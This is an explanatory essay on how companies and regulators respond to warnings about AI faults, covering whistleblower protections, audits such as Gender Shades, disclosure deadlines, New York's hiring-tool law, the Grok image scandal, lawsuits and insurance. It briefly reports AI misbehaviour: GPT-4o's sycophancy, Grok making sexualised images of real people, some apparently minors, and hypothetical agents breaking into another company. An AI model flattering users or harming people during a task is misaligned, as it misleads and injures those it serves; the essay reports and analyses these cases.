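OpenAI released the GPT-4o update partly because it had no rule that made sycophancy a reason to stop a release, and it did not report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police because its rule for reporting was too narrow. Writing more rules would solve only part of the problem. Companies also need someone who can act on a serious doubt that no rule covers, and they need to regularly review the cases their rules exclude.

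Both cases come from OpenAI, and the public knows about them because they ended badly. Outsiders cannot count the launches that OpenAI delayed or the dangerous users it reported in time. The cases show how a warning can fail to lead to action, but not how often this happens or whether OpenAI handles warnings worse than its competitors.

A company could learn much more from an experiment. It could take 400 incoming reports, give a random half a named owner and a deadline, and leave the rest in the ordinary queue. If 26% of the first group and 16% of the second led to a working repair, chance alone probably wouldn't explain the difference. The company could test a five-day pause or a direct line to the board similarly, but it would need many more launches than reports of this kind usually involve.

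### Employees who take their concerns outside

An employee whose report stalls can take it to the authorities, at some personal risk. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he left a company because he expected to become its whistleblower and had no protection.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given some AI company staff legal protection when they report safety problems. Frontier developers may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, so a report can reach the board even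 if the employee's manager doesn't pass it on.

The protection covers a narrow group, so an engineer who works on advertising and learns of a danger by chance may not qualify. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that protect employees in any industry who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York usually expects employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

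These laws would probably not have helped an OpenAI employee who wanted to call the Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge account. SB 53 was not yet in force, it does not list foreign police among the recipients, and the danger was far below its catastrophe threshold. The general laws mainly concern an employer's own conduct, but this danger came from a customer. None of the three states' laws clearly protects someone who takes a concern to a newspaper.

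A company's own policies can also discourage people from speaking up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for its "speak-up culture". Any employee could raise a concern, but the framework guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition after journalists revealed it.

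David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also called the company's culture "broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

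Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. There is no reported link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make colleagues more cautious about sharing a concern, especially if they are unsure whether doing so would count as whistleblowing or leaking.

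Robinson saw many launches from the inside, and his complaint about their pace matches what ethics staff at other companies have told researchers since 2019. But others who worked on the same launches may disagree. His main argument, which is easier to assess than his view of the culture, is that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. Trial and error worked tolerably well for GPT-4o because OpenAI could restore the old model within days. It works much less well when a model's agents break into another company, because withdrawing the model does not recover the data they have taken.

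## Outside pressure that makes a company act on a finding

A company may leave a confirmed fault in place if repairing it would cost more than the fault does. Outsiders can change that by making the fault more expensive. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs that organisations had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of the AI incidents they studied, but typically only after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. Incidents that become public attract the most pressure, so the share for all faults is probably lower.

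### Naming companies in public

Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, all did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the findings privately to all three companies seven weeks before naming the companies in public.

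*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. By then the three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. The table shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
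|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points |

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced new versions of their systems, so they were clearly paying attention to the audit. Naming rivals together may have added to the pressure, since customers could compare them.

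The comparison does not prove that naming the companies caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may have improved just as much from a worse start. The named companies may also have already been planning upgrades. A stronger test would be to audit ten companies, name five at random, and test all ten again a year later.

Naming a company publicly can also lead it to make narrow fixes. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender classification. Auditors had publicly tested both companies on that task, and both had since released updates for it. Amazon's update is further evidence that naming companies gets them to act, but the companies may have fixed only what the auditors measured. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. Depending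 on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

Most audits achieve less than Gender Shades did. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also reviewed audits by journalists, civil society, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some had led to accountability, meaning results such as a redesigned product, a recall, a new company policy or a legal ban. The paper links an audit's success to its design, its methods and the institution behind it. It treats communication and advocacy as a stage of the audit, because somebody has to take the results to people who can use them. Gender Shades fits that account. It tested named products on sale, its launch drew wide press coverage, and civil rights groups and a US senator cited it in letters demanding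 action.

The academic sample came mainly from computing conferences, so it may have missed influential audits published elsewhere. Still, it suggests that publishing an accurate result is seldom enough to make a company act. Naming a company publicly works best when it has a well-known brand and customers who can switch to a competitor. It will have less effect on a little-known supplier whose customers never hear of the audit or do not mind the fault.

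### A deadline before publication

Google's security team Project Zero gives a software owner 90 days to fix a flaw before making the flaw public. If the owner fixes it in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. The team may allow 14 extra days for a fix that is nearly ready. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days, and the owner can ask for three more. In July 2025 the team also began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting each flaw, without describing the flaw.

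With a fixed deadline, the owner cannot keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report, and researchers don't have to judge every excuse for delay. Owners repaired 93% of the flaws that Project Zero reported. Repairs took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Owners missed the deadline for only one flaw in 2021, although they needed the grace period for 14%.

The deadline may not be the only reason companies act on Project Zero's reports, because the reports are expert work and large companies take them seriously. In a better comparison, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied flaws in many companies' software and found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

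Some AI faults suit this system well. If a bug shows one user's conversations to another, the developer can repair its own servers for everyone at once, and 90 days would be more than enough time. A jailbreak is harder to handle because it may never be clearly fixed. If a new filter cuts an attack's success rate from 65% to 3%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher could reasonably say that the flaw is still there, even if the developer reasonably calls the filter a large improvement. A bias learned in training may have to wait for the next model, and the developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

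A deadline can still work for faults that can't be fully fixed if it applies to the company's response. By day 90, the company would have to reduce the fault as far as it could, measure how often it still occurred, and give that figure to the researcher. The researcher would then publish the figure but could withhold the text of an attack that still worked. Readers would have to take the figure on trust unless a second tester could see that text.

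How much notice a company gets before a fault is published should depend on whether early publication would help attackers more than it helps users. Faults that no attacker can exploit hardly justify a delay. If a chatbot gives the wrong maximum dose of a common painkiller, publication warns patients without helping attackers, so a few days' notice to the company is enough.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

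Publicity puts less pressure on a company that can decide for itself whether it has anything to publish. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for racial and sex bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

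For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Someone who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did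 not apply to them.

The reports that employers did post give impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because posting it gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while hiding it risks only a fine from an agency that seldom checks.

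Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit and had found 116 by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Some employers and auditors had overwritten the previous year's report by posting the new one at the same web address. Missing data could also hide bias. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 260 of 1,000 women, women's selection rate is 0.87 times men's. But if another 400 applicants did not give their sex, all 400 were women, and the tool selected 40 of them, the true ratio is 0.71.

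The law did change some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in the city, and *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) describes others that avoided such tools altogether. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

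### What weak enforcement looked like

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to enforce the law, and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

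In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years that helps explain the silence. The comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

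Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, set up a way to find violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. Applicants rarely learn that software rejected them, so a department that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

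Enforcement may now become stricter. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities. These changes make penalties more likely, but employers can still decide that their own tools are exempt.

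More frequent checks would do more than larger fines to make companies get audits. A single violation that continued all year could cost at most $547,500. If an audit cost $20,000 and the chance of that maximum fine were 1%, the expected fine would be about $5,500, so a company would save money by skipping the audit. Doubling the maximum fine would raise the expected fine to only about $11,000, while raising the chance to 5% would raise it to about $27,000, which is more than the audit costs.

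A law that requires a bias audit also needs to set a standard for the results, which New York's does not. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains, but the state does not require a bias audit. An employer subject to both laws would have to test its AI for bias and could not lawfully keep using it if it had a discriminatory effect.

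### How regulators made X restrict Grok

Regulators with stronger powers forced a change to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, within weeks. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and some children to make them look almost naked, and it posted the results publicly.

- 2 January 2026: Reuters reported on the images, after women had complained publicly about finding altered pictures of themselves.
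- 5 January: Ofcom, the British regulator of online safety, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself.
- 9 January: X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers.
- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok.
- 12 January: Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- 14 January: California's attorney general opened another. Hours later, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing.
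- 23 January: Malaysia restored access, having confirmed that X had added safeguards.

Ofcom acted on complaints and press coverage, not on an audit or formal flaw report. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, soon reported on about 20,000 images that Grok had made around the New Year. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

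A similar warning in August 2025 had much less effect. A journalist at The Verge had found that Grok's video tool produced topless fakes of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity, and consumer groups had asked American authorities to investigate. By January there were many more victims, and anyone on X could see the evidence. The authorities now involved could also block the service or, in Ofcom's case, impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. So many of them acted at once that nobody can say which one led X to act.

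X's repair was also incomplete, and it worked better in public than in private. Grok's public account largely stopped producing sexualised images, but when Reuters journalists tested the chatbot privately, it made them in 45 of their first 55 attempts, even after they told it that the people shown had not consented. A regulator that orders a change therefore has to test every version of the product before it closes the case.

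### Lawsuits

People who have been harmed can sue without waiting for a regulator. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Other families also sued, and in October 2025 the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it also faced pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which was studying such chatbots, and from California, which had just passed a law on them. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle several of the cases.

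A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that few outside auditors would see. But the person harmed has to know about the harm, show what caused it and have enough at stake to interest a lawyer. Cases take years, and a settlement can leave the documents secret and the legal question unresolved.

Group claims can help when each person's loss is small or hard to prove. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed applicants over 40 to join a lawsuit over alleged age discrimination by Workday's screening software. The lawsuit is against the software's supplier, whereas Local Law 144 puts duties only on the employers that use such software.

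### Buyers and insurers

A buyer can demand a repair without proving that anyone broke the law. Its contract can require the supplier to report faults, correct them by a set date, and refund the price if it does not. Since April 2026, American federal agencies have had to stop using any high-impact AI system that does not meet minimum requirements for testing and monitoring, unless they get a waiver. An agency that depends on a system may find it easier to get a waiver than to replace the system.

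Purchasing rules work best for large buyers that can switch suppliers. A clinic that spends $10,000 a year on a tool has little influence over its supplier, but 200 such clinics that negotiate together control $2 million a year.

An insurer can require a repair as a condition of cover, or charge a higher premium until the company makes it. If a repair costs $300,000 and lowers the premium by $100,000 a year, it pays for itself in three years. This works only if the insurer can tell a repaired system from a faulty one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties its cover to audits against its own standard. Other insurers may stop covering AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An uninsured company has more reason to be careful because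 it bears the loss itself, but if it goes bankrupt, the people it harmed may get nothing.

### When pressure discourages companies from looking

This pressure may backfire, because a company that suffers for every fault it finds has a reason to test less, keep fewer records and let in fewer outsiders. The New York employers that paid for audits and hid them are evidence of this, and Wright and colleagues connect their behaviour to research on "deliberate ignorance" in other regulated industries. Companies can also obstruct outsiders. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its network, and said it was protecting users' privacy.

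The objection is strongest against rules under which a company's main risk comes from its own honest reports. It is weaker where outsiders can test the product themselves. Gender Shades tested services that any software developer could buy, so the companies could not have prevented its findings by declining to test their own products.

Regulators can also make hiding a fault cost more than reporting it. If the fine is $1 million for a fault the company reports and $10 million for one it hides, hiding costs less on average only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. If outsiders would uncover just one hidden fault in 20, the fine for hiding would have to exceed $20 million.

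The US Environmental Protection Agency has used a version of this approach since 1995. A company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Connecticut will offer employers a milder incentive from October 2027, when courts hearing discrimination claims may consider whether an employer tested its hiring tool for bias. Neither arrangement should protect a company that finds a fault and doesn't fix it. Companies will also keep hiding faults they expect nobody else to find, so lower penalties for self-reporting need to be combined with independent testing.
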